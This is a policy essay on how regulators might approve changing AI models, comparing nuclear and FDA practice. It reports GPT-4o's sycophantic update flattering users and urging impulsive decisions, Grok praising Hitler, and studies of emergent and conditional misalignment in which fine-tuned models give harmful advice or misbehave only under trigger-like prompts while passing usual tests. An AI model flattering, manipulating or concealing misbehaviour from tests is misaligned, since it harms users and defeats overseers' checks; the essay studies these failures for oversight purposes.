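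Private auditors can offer higher pay, which is a fair argument for them. But several competing IVOs would recruit from the same small group of people, and each would need its own tests and secure computers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster as well as more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. Under cost recovery, the regulator could also offer higher salaries and charge them to the developers, provided that Congress or Parliament exempted it from ordinary civil service pay.

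## Models that changed after release: where the comparison fails

The estimate of 115 inspectors covers only new models. Developers also change models that people are already using, sometimes without announcing it. Two such changes went badly wrong in 2025, and each time the developer publicly explained what it had done.

### The update that made GPT-4o a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health.

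OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes to the model's training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. In this kind of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

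The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks. Staff ran automated tests in areas including mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No test before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

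The company watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update. Westinghouse sorted its own changes to the AP1000 by their likely effect, and under that scheme this update might well have gone into a category that needed no approval. A rule that put all new weights in the highest category would have sent it to the regulator, but a regulator that relied on the same tests would probably have approved it.

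### The old instructions in Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version of it replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and explained how to break into a user's house. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before. The update accidentally brought back some discarded instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore echoed the extremists who were writing to it.

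xAI noticed the posts that morning. It ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible, and it disabled the bot 16 hours after the update. It then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

In a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters (its weights), training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the model were unaffected. She also wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. But she called this update unintended, so it seems unlikely that anyone had tested the bot with the old instructions in place. xAI later added further pre-release tests.

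That may not be the full explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the previous weekend xAI had also told Grok, in its published instructions, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Members of Congress asked why they should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the model's weights. Outsiders could not separate these causes. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers were still asking the company how it tested the model before deployment.

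On xAI's account, an inspector who checked the fingerprint of Grok's weights on 8 July would have found nothing wrong. The design reference for an AI model therefore has to include the system prompt. An inspector could then compare the approved prompt with the prompt in a sample of requests and see the extra lines. Even a daily comparison might have come too late for a fault that lasted 16 hours, so the developer's software should check each update automatically and block any that does not match.

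### Narrow training with wide effects

In hindsight, it is easy to see why rewarding a model for pleasing people might make it flatter them, but some training has side effects that are much harder to guess.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. They named the effect "emergent misalignment". Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

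*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user asked for ten ways to make money fast, the version trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

The team also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they linked to toxic characters in the text GPT-4o had learned from, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it improved the misaligned versions. The effect may be so broad because fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows how to imitate, and that character behaves badly on subjects other than cars. About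 200 good training examples were enough to bring the model's test results back to normal.

Later work has made the effect look less regular. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models they tried. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven cases where they found it, stopping training earlier avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to apparently minor properties of the data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a model almost at once largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

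Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, though it also lost some ability, which may account for part of the score. The two newest models barely changed, with Gemma-4-31B averaging 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B averaging 0.001. The Qwen result may reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model, because the method left one of the main mechanisms untouched in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

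The newer models might reassure an inspector somewhat, but a test can easily miss the effect of training on insecure code. Across the eight models, this training produced a score of zero on Betley's eight original questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' scale.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as code. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous ones that were all for fish. The model behaved well towards a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

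They also found that after further training on 10,000 good examples, models trained on insecure code could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training. The recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after 200 examples may therefore partly reflect the limits of the test.

### Why inspectors cannot reassess only the affected parts

ONR reassesses only the parts of a reactor that a change affects, which works because engineers can trace how the parts depend on each other. Nobody can do this reliably for a model's weights. A developer that had fine-tuned a model on programming data might reasonably repeat its tests of coding and hacking and skip the ones on medical advice. But in Betley's experiment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming, which the coding and hacking tests would have missed.

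These experiments show that the subject of the training is a poor guide to where a model will be damaged. Whether there is any damage at all can depend on the model, the length of the training and even the length of the answers, so an inspector cannot use these findings to draw up a list of parts to check. Most fine-tuning does not use deliberately bad data, and the experiments do not show that ordinary updates usually damage a model.

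The rule still works for components that are separate. If a developer replaces a filter that screens requests, the weights don't change, and the inspector can concentrate on the filter and whatever relies on it. When the weights do change, the internal pattern that Wang and colleagues found may eventually help, since it sometimes signaled misalignment before the model's answers did. But misalignment is only one side effect, and an inspector would need to know about the others too.

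### More capability from the same weights

Even a model that nobody has changed can become more dangerous if its users let it work for longer or give it better tools and scaffolding.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the first of these in 2026. It gave models hacking tasks and limited how many tokens, or fragments of text, each could process. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million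 tokens.

The extra tokens cost money but take little skill to use. In an earlier set of simulated attacks, AISI found that using ten times as many tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and noted that the operator needed no particular technical skill.

Scaffolding has effects of a similar size. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same research and reasoning tasks under three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 if runs that failed because of a software fault are counted as wrong. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, so not all of the difference comes from how it organised the work. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only six points.

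Sometimes a single instruction is enough to improve an agent's performance. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, encouraged an agent to stop and report when it was in difficulty, after which a simple program told it to carry on. This raised average scores on a set of puzzle games by between 1.4 and 7.3 points, though the agent also used more computation. People also no longer have to write the scaffolding themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the best scaffold raised a model's score on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs from 0.489 to 0.912.

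MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that extra computation per answer brings diminishing returns, and argues that the computation used in training still limits what a model can do. AISI saw large gains mainly where a model could check its own work, as in programming and hacking. On a health test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

A regulator could deal with some of this in advance. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case includes a margin for a year of better scaffolding and prompting. That margin should probably be wide, because AISI found that the first model's horizon grew sixfold through spending alone. Testers should therefore try several budgets, including the largest that a determined attacker could afford, and record whether the results are still improving when they stop. The approval could then limit how many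 tokens the developer lets a customer use on one task. Customers might get around the limit by dividing a task among several accounts, and it would not restrict anyone running a model from published weights.

### Twenty-one models during one assessment

The indicative length of a full GDA is 48 months. The regulators' new target is two years, or about three with initiation.

Anthropic's main series of models for 2026 shows how much would change in that time. Opus 4.6 came out in February, according to AISI. Opus 4.7 followed, and then Opus 4.8, which the programmer Simon Willison wrote about on 28 May. By October, *Doc2Harness* (2026) had compared these three with Opus 5, and by November, *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had tested Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore released four new models in the nine months after Opus 4.6, or about one every ten weeks.

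OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came at nearly the same rate, with five major ones in the model's first year in ChatGPT. If both rates continued, a reactor-length assessment would see this many changes:

| Length of assessment | New Opus models | Major updates to a model like GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 months (full GDA) | 21 | 20 |
| 36 months (new target plus initiation) | 16 | 15 |
| 24 months (new target alone) | 11 | 10 |

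The first column is a low estimate of Anthropic's output. Adding Mythos and the model behind Fable 5 would raise the 48-month figure from 21 to 32. Including changes to system prompts and scaffolding, which are far more numerous, would raise it further.

The new versions are also more than minor revisions. *Doc2Harness* tests how well models can build the software that runs coding agents. Opus 4.6 scored 28%, Opus 4.7 32%, Opus 4.8 38% and Opus 5 47%. A regulator that had started assessing Opus 4.6 in February would still have been in the first step of a GDA when Opus 5 appeared.

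A 30-day review, the longest the American order allows before a model goes to trusted partners, would take up about 43% of the ten weeks before the next Opus model. A four-year GDA takes up 40% of the ten-year life of a DAC. These are similar shares of a product's useful life, so the pace of new models does not by itself rule out reviewing each one. Updates are the bigger difficulty. If a developer also had to submit every major update to an older model for a 30-day review, and the reviews ran one after another, it would have a model under review for about 60 days in every 70.

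### Which of the replies hold

Reactor designs change too. Westinghouse made more than 1,500 changes to the AP1000 in under five years, and ONR still approved it, so a regulator can approve a product that keeps changing. But the British AP1000 had not been built, so ONR could take its time assessing the changes, whereas an AI update can reach millions of people on the day the developer finishes it. ONR also relied on tracing the effects of each change, which does not work for changes to a model's weights.

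Automatic testing can replace much of that step. ONR could not reassess the whole AP1000 after each modification, but computers can repeat an entire set of AI tests after every update. Domingues and colleagues assessed 104 fine-tuned versions using 3,202 test items, with other models grading the answers. For any fault that people already know how to measure, repeated testing is a better safeguard than any available for reactors.

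Testing each update does much less to catch faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's test results for the April update looked good. Dubiński and colleagues' models also did well on the usual questions, and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data. To catch this, testers would need to know what the model was trained on, so the developer should have to tell them with each update. People should also keep trying the model by hand. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update but could not say exactly what was wrong. Under ONR's system, their unease would have justified a Regulatory Query, which the company would have had to answer before launch.

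*Certified Safe* would let a developer fine-tune an approved model to correct a safety problem if it gave notice and repeated some of the tests, usually without taking the model out of service. The proposal is right not to delay urgent fixes. Repeating only some of the tests is harder to defend now, because evidence on emergent misalignment suggests the developer will not know which ones to choose. The developer should repeat all the automatic tests, which need not take long, and could run the slower expert tests while the model is in use. An update like GPT-4o's, which was meant to improve the product, is not urgent and could wait for both kinds of test.

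Developers can quickly restore an earlier version of a model, an advantage over reactor vendors, who cannot do the same with a concrete base. Developers should have to keep the previous approved version ready to run, along with its system prompt and filters. But someone has to notice the fault first. Flattery and praise for Hitler are easy to notice, yet OpenAI still took about three days from the start of its rollout to recognise the flattery. If a model started putting subtle flaws into its users' software, they might go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old version would also not retrieve weapon instructions that somebody had already copied, or weights that the developer had published.

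The remaining reply is to approve something that lasts longer than a model, such as a model family, so that approval of Opus 4.6 would extend to Opus 4.7. This would save the most work, but it is the weakest reply because developers choose their models' names, and models with similar names can behave very differently. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, where lower scores were better, Qwen3-32B scored 0.197 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, while Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. These successors improved, but the next ones might not, and the regulator would have to test them to find out. A family approval could work for small revisions if it set a capability limit and lapsed when a new version exceeded it. Judging by the *Doc2Harness* results, Opus 5 would probably have needed a new approval.

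The regulator could instead approve the developer's process for testing and releasing changes. This fits the two incidents better, because both were failures of process. xAI let discarded instructions back into a live product, and OpenAI had no test for flattery and overruled the people who sensed a problem. The regulator could decide which changes the developer may make alone, which need a full set of automatic tests, and which need the regulator's agreement. Some regulators already do something similar when they approve certain changes to AI products in advance. Approving the process would be closer to ONR's licensing of the company that runs a reactor than to GDA.

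A process can also be weaker in practice than its description suggests. Lim described xAI's process as rigorous, and OpenAI thought it had the right checks in place. The inspector would need to choose recent updates at random and ask what had changed, who had objected and who had decided to go ahead. Asking this about the April update would have revealed the testers' doubts. Process approval would still not cover anyone who downloads published weights and fine-tunes them, since no regulator would have approved that person's process.

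## Regulators that already approve AI: nuclear plants and medical devices

Two regulators have had to decide how to approve AI products that may change after approval. ONR, which assesses reactor designs, also judges what AI may do inside nuclear plants, and its approach is to limit the harm a faulty model could cause. The FDA approves medical devices that their makers intend to retrain once hospitals are using them, and it can approve a list of future changes together with the original device.

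### Weld images and radioactive sludge

In a 2024 paper, ONR reported that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI for a critical safety or security function.

To prepare for such uses, ONR has run regulatory sandboxes, in which inspectors and companies work through a proposal together before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the latest, which involved four companies and finished in March 2026.

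Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want AI to make the first inspection of X-ray images of welds. One model would separate images that show defects from those that don't, and another would judge which defects need action. A radiographer would then review every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the others. ONR's report puts the benefit at around £20 million for a typical new power station.

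The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Testers could meet it with only 29 defective welds if the model found every defect, whereas testing a frontier model for the rare failures that matter most takes tens of thousands of conversations. But the developers have trained and tested the weld models only on images of defects, so the results don't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm over a sound weld.

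The other proposals came from Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites. In one, a camera films radioactive sludge as it drops, and a model estimates how runny the sludge is from the shape of each drop. The model then advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to judge at least two drops correctly in every set of three. In another, a model picks out particular items from mixed waste. Its detection performance is currently about 80%.

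Such figures would be unacceptable for a reactor's protection system, but they may be good enough here because the model does not make the final decision. A qualified person decides how full the sludge container should be, and a conventional gamma detector checks the items the sorting model has picked. People now sort this waste without ever putting an item in the wrong category, and the company wants to keep that record while working faster.

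ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. It added that this was not a formal regulatory position and that much would depend on the detailed design.

### Why inspectors cannot trace the design of a trained model

To build safety software, engineers normally write requirements for the whole system, divide these into requirements for each part, write code to meet them, and test each part against its requirements. An inspector can then pick any requirement and find the code that fulfils it.

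With a trained model, the middle of this chain is missing. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy, explains that the training data in effect become the specification. A company might require a model to identify people in pictures, and train it on thousands of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule the model should follow, and the model may learn a different rule from the one the company intended. A company that could write down the correct output for every input would probably use ordinary software instead.

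This weakens both kinds of evidence that ONR expects for computer-based safety systems. One is "production excellence", which means showing that the developer followed good practice at every stage, so that each stage prevented faults or caught earlier ones. AI developers have little settled practice to follow, and they cannot find faults by reading a model's weights as they can by reading code.

The other kind is independent checking, which for a trained model consists mostly of testing it from the outside. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values. If a program responds correctly at 300°C and 310°C, an engineer who has read the code can be confident about 305°C. But a trained model can go wrong at 305°C for no visible reason. Its inputs are also often images or video, which have far too many possible variations to test them all.

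Correcting a known error is also harder, because changing the training data to fix one mistake can alter the model's behaviour on every other input. Adelard concludes that building enough confidence in the AI component itself is very unlikely to be feasible. The safety case therefore has to be about the system around it.

### Limiting what the AI can affect

ONR's first sandbox, in 2023, had reached the same conclusion. An edited version of its report in Operations Engineer advises that if an AI component's failure could have significant consequences, users should assume it will fail and set its probability of failure to 1 in the analysis. The company then has to show that the plant would still be safe.

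Adelard sets out three arguments that a company could use, singly or together:

- **Nothing the AI does can cause harm.** For example, a model might adjust the flow through a pipe while a mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening too far. The company would have to show that every permitted setting is safe.
- **Something else will prevent the harm.** A separate monitor detects a problem and puts the system into a safe state or hands control to a person.
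- **The AI removes more risk than it adds.** A robot might occasionally make a mistake but save people from entering a radioactive area.

The first argument is the most convincing, but it shows very little about the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator connected to the same valve would be just as safe. To meet the ALARP standard, the company must also show that the AI is a better choice than conventional equipment.

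Monitors can check the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. An input monitor might reject images taken in poor light if the developer trained the model only on well-lit ones. An output monitor might block any instruction that would close two cooling valves at once. Monitors of the internal state are less reliable because they often use the model's own confidence score. Adelard warns against treating this score as the probability that the answer is right.

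A company that confines a model to a few outputs can monitor it more easily, but the model becomes less useful. This loss is smallest when conventional software can check an answer more easily than it can find one. For example, if an AI proposes a thousand designs for a component and a reliable simulation rejects 999 of them, the company still has one good design.

A person is often a poor substitute for a conventional monitor. An operator who supervises an AI has to notice a fault in time to act, and people who see a system work well for months tend to stop checking it. Adelard's companion *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) therefore grades risk partly by how easily someone could detect a failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety functions counts as low risk if it is detectable, but medium risk if the wrong answer would look plausible.

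ONR also sees value in starting with strict controls. A company could have people check most of the AI's decisions at first, measure how often the AI was wrong, and then drop any controls that proved unnecessary. The company would need to plan for this when designing the plant, because it could not add human inspectors later to a sorting line with no room for them.

### Whether ONR accepts retraining in service

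Some AI systems continue to adjust their own weights during use. In 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators mentioned this as a possible benefit, writing that AI could be "dynamically retrained" with new information, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*.

ONR has not endorsed it for any particular use. Its latest sandbox considered only models that stay fixed after training. Adelard thinks a company is unlikely to be able to justify a model that keeps learning in operation, because the company would have to show in advance that everything the model might later learn to do was safe. Adelard would allow an exception where the plant could tolerate any behaviour by the model, as with the mechanically limited valve.

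A company can instead take the model out of use, retrain it and test the new version. Adelard expects any change to the training data or method to need complete revalidation, since even presenting the same data in a different order can significantly alter the result. ONR says that not every change requires this and wants companies to assess the effect of each one.

The two positions are compatible for a change outside the model, such as replacing a camera with an identical one. They conflict if a company retrains a model on a small amount of new data and wants to repeat only some of the tests. Adelard has the better argument in that case, because the evidence on emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data.

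### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A medical device company in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This burdens makers of AI devices, who can improve them whenever they collect more data. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make changes that follow the plan without another application.

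The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each one
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks

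The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same structure and explains what each part should contain. The list of modifications should be short and specific, and the company must be able to test every item on it. The protocol covers the data the company will use, its retraining methods, its tests and their pass marks, and how it will deliver updates and tell users about them. The company should keep the test data separate from the training data and generally collect the two sets at different hospitals.

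The FDA wants the company to set the pass marks before it has any results, whereas under *Certified Safe* the two sides could still be negotiating them once results are in.

### A patient monitor that needs fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

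The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The maker collects data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol specifies. The update passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and the maker can show statistically that it still detects more than 88% of emergencies. If the new version's true detection rate is also 90%, the maker would need recordings of about 1,400 emergencies to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 88%. Once the update passes, the maker can release it, revise the label, inform users and keep a record.

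The plan compares each update with the original device rather than the previous update, so that small losses don't add up. If each of five updates could be two points worse than the one before, the software might end up detecting only 80% of emergencies even though every update had passed.

In a second version of the story, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict an emergency before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must apply again even though the device has improved.

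The FDA's other examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Change | New application? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesion software | Works on two more smartphones | No | The plan set minimum camera standards, and both phones meet them |
| Skin lesion software | Uses images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan did not include this kind of camera |
| Skin lesion software | Patients use it without a doctor | Yes | This brings risks that the plan did not consider |
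| Ventilator software | The maker retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but judges the results against a different reference standard | Yes | The plan included the change, but the maker did not follow the protocol |

A company that wants to change the plan itself will generally also need a new application. Otherwise it could approve any change to its own product by first adding that change to the list.

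The FDA goes further than ONR and will also consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically. The FDA suggests that makers set firm limits on what the software may change. The two regulators probably differ because of what they oversee. A medical device has a narrow purpose with a measurable success rate, and a faulty one is unlikely to cause a disaster on the scale of a reactor accident.

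The weak point is that the company decides for itself whether a change fits the plan. The FDA does not review each update, and when the company next applies, the FDA expects only a summary of the changes already made. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized, but it first has to discover the departure. Companies must keep records of each change, and inspectors would need to check a good sample of them to find violations.

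### What the European rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

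For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply. In principle, these rules could permit the kind of learning in operation that Adelard considers nearly impossible to justify in a nuclear plant.

The European version has less outside scrutiny than the American one. If a high-risk system is not part of an already regulated product, the provider usually assesses its own compliance, so it would also approve its own list of future changes.

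These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter agree that, by the time they release each model, they will give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

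A developer must update that report if it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, further training, or the addition of new tools that let the model do more. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

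This is a stronger rule on updates than the July text of the American FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer publish its new report at the same time as the change. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the developer goes ahead, and the developer decides whether an update is significant enough to need a new one. OpenAI might well have decided that the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was not significant enough.

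The Commission uses a different test for companies that modify somebody else's model. Its 2025 guidelines suggest that such a company should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how the training changes the model. The 6,000 examples that Betley's team used on GPT-4o would have taken a tiny fraction of that computation.

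### Safety cases that the developer updates continually

A report that the developer updates every six months can be wrong for most of the time between updates. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose software that would help a developer notice sooner when the report is wrong. They adapt methods from self-driving cars, whose makers also have to keep a safety argument accurate while the product and its surroundings change.

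The developer first writes the safety case in a form that a computer can check, with explicit links from each claim to its evidence. It then attaches measurable indicators to the claims and sets a limit for each indicator. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful. People then decide whether to gather more evidence, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The paper applies the method to a template for a safety case about hacking.

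For example, a developer might claim that customers cannot use its model to complete a particular simulated attack. Part of the evidence could be AISI's finding that no model completed one such attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. The indicator would be the maximum number of tokens a customer may use on one task. If a product team raised this limit from 10 million to 40 million, the software would flag the claim that day. Without the software, the safety staff might not hear of the change until the next review.

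The method would catch communication mistakes like this one quite well. It would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because OpenAI was not measuring it. It also cannot repair an argument that was wrong from the start, and Cârlan and colleagues accept that the quality of the original safety case matters most. A regulator could also ask to get the alerts when the developer does, which would make it harder for the developer to ignore an awkward one just before a launch.

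### Whether these methods extend to general-purpose models

ONR's approach needs a boundary that ordinary engineering can enforce, and some uses of general-purpose models have one. If an AI agent pays a company's invoices, conventional software can refuse any payment above £500, reject unknown suppliers and cap the daily total. An inspector could then assume that the agent always fails and calculate the most the company could lose.

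A public chatbot has no such boundary. Its output is text, and no simple program can distinguish a harmless chemistry answer from a dangerous one, so the monitor has to be another AI model, which is hard to assure for the same reasons as the chatbot. If an inspector assumed that the chatbot would help every attacker who asked, the safety case would rely entirely on that monitor and on controls over who could open an account. If the developer had published the weights, the safety case could rely on neither. The approach is therefore more useful for approving particular products than for approving the model behind them.

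The FDA's plans face a different obstacle because they assume that a device has an intended use. The maker of the patient monitor can leave out the new ability to predict emergencies until the FDA has assessed it. But a chatbot's developer may not know what new abilities the latest update has added, and users can exploit them before anyone advertises them.

A plan could still cover some changes if it limited what the model was able to do as well as what the developer did to it. The entries below are invented for a chatbot that a developer runs on its own servers:

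| Planned change | Test before release | What would need a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the filter on new attacks | It blocks at least as many of a fixed set of attacks as the first approved filter | Removing a subject from the filter |
| Fine-tune the model to correct mistakes | It passes every automatic test, and its dangerous capabilities stay below an agreed ceiling | A new kind of training signal, or a result above the ceiling |
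| Let customers use more tokens on each task | Testers repeat the hacking tests at the new limit | A limit higher than any that the testers tried |
| Revise the system prompt | Software confirms that only the listed sections have changed, and the model repeats the refusal tests | An instruction that gives the model a new tool |

The GPT-4o update shows why such a plan needs to be specific. The update did well in OpenAI's tests, so pass marks alone would not have stopped it. If a plan had listed the permitted training signals, OpenAI would have needed to submit a new application before adding one based on users' ratings, much as the ventilator company had to apply again after changing its reference standard. A plan that merely allowed OpenAI to "improve the use of feedback" would have permitted the update without a new application.

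The plan would have helped less with Grok, because a company can break its plan by accident as easily as any other rule. The automatic comparison in the table's last row would have helped only if the release software ran it every time.

Most big improvements would fall outside any plan. A new base model has new weights, unknown abilities and often new tools, so it would need a full review. Even for smaller updates, the regulator would have to keep adding tests as people discovered new faults. The FDA and the maker of the patient monitor, by contrast, can agree on two measurements and keep them unchanged for years.

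Companies that build a regulated product on somebody else's general-purpose model also need control over when that model changes. ONR holds the nuclear operator legally responsible even if a contractor supplies the AI, and expects supply arrangements that make every update secure and traceable. A hospital supplier using a chatbot developer's API would need the same arrangements, because it could not honestly promise the FDA that only planned changes would occur if the developer could replace the underlying model overnight. The supplier would have to buy access to a fixed version, with its fingerprint and enough notice to test a replacement. Because developers replace their models quickly, the supplier would also need old versions to stay available long after most customers had moved on.
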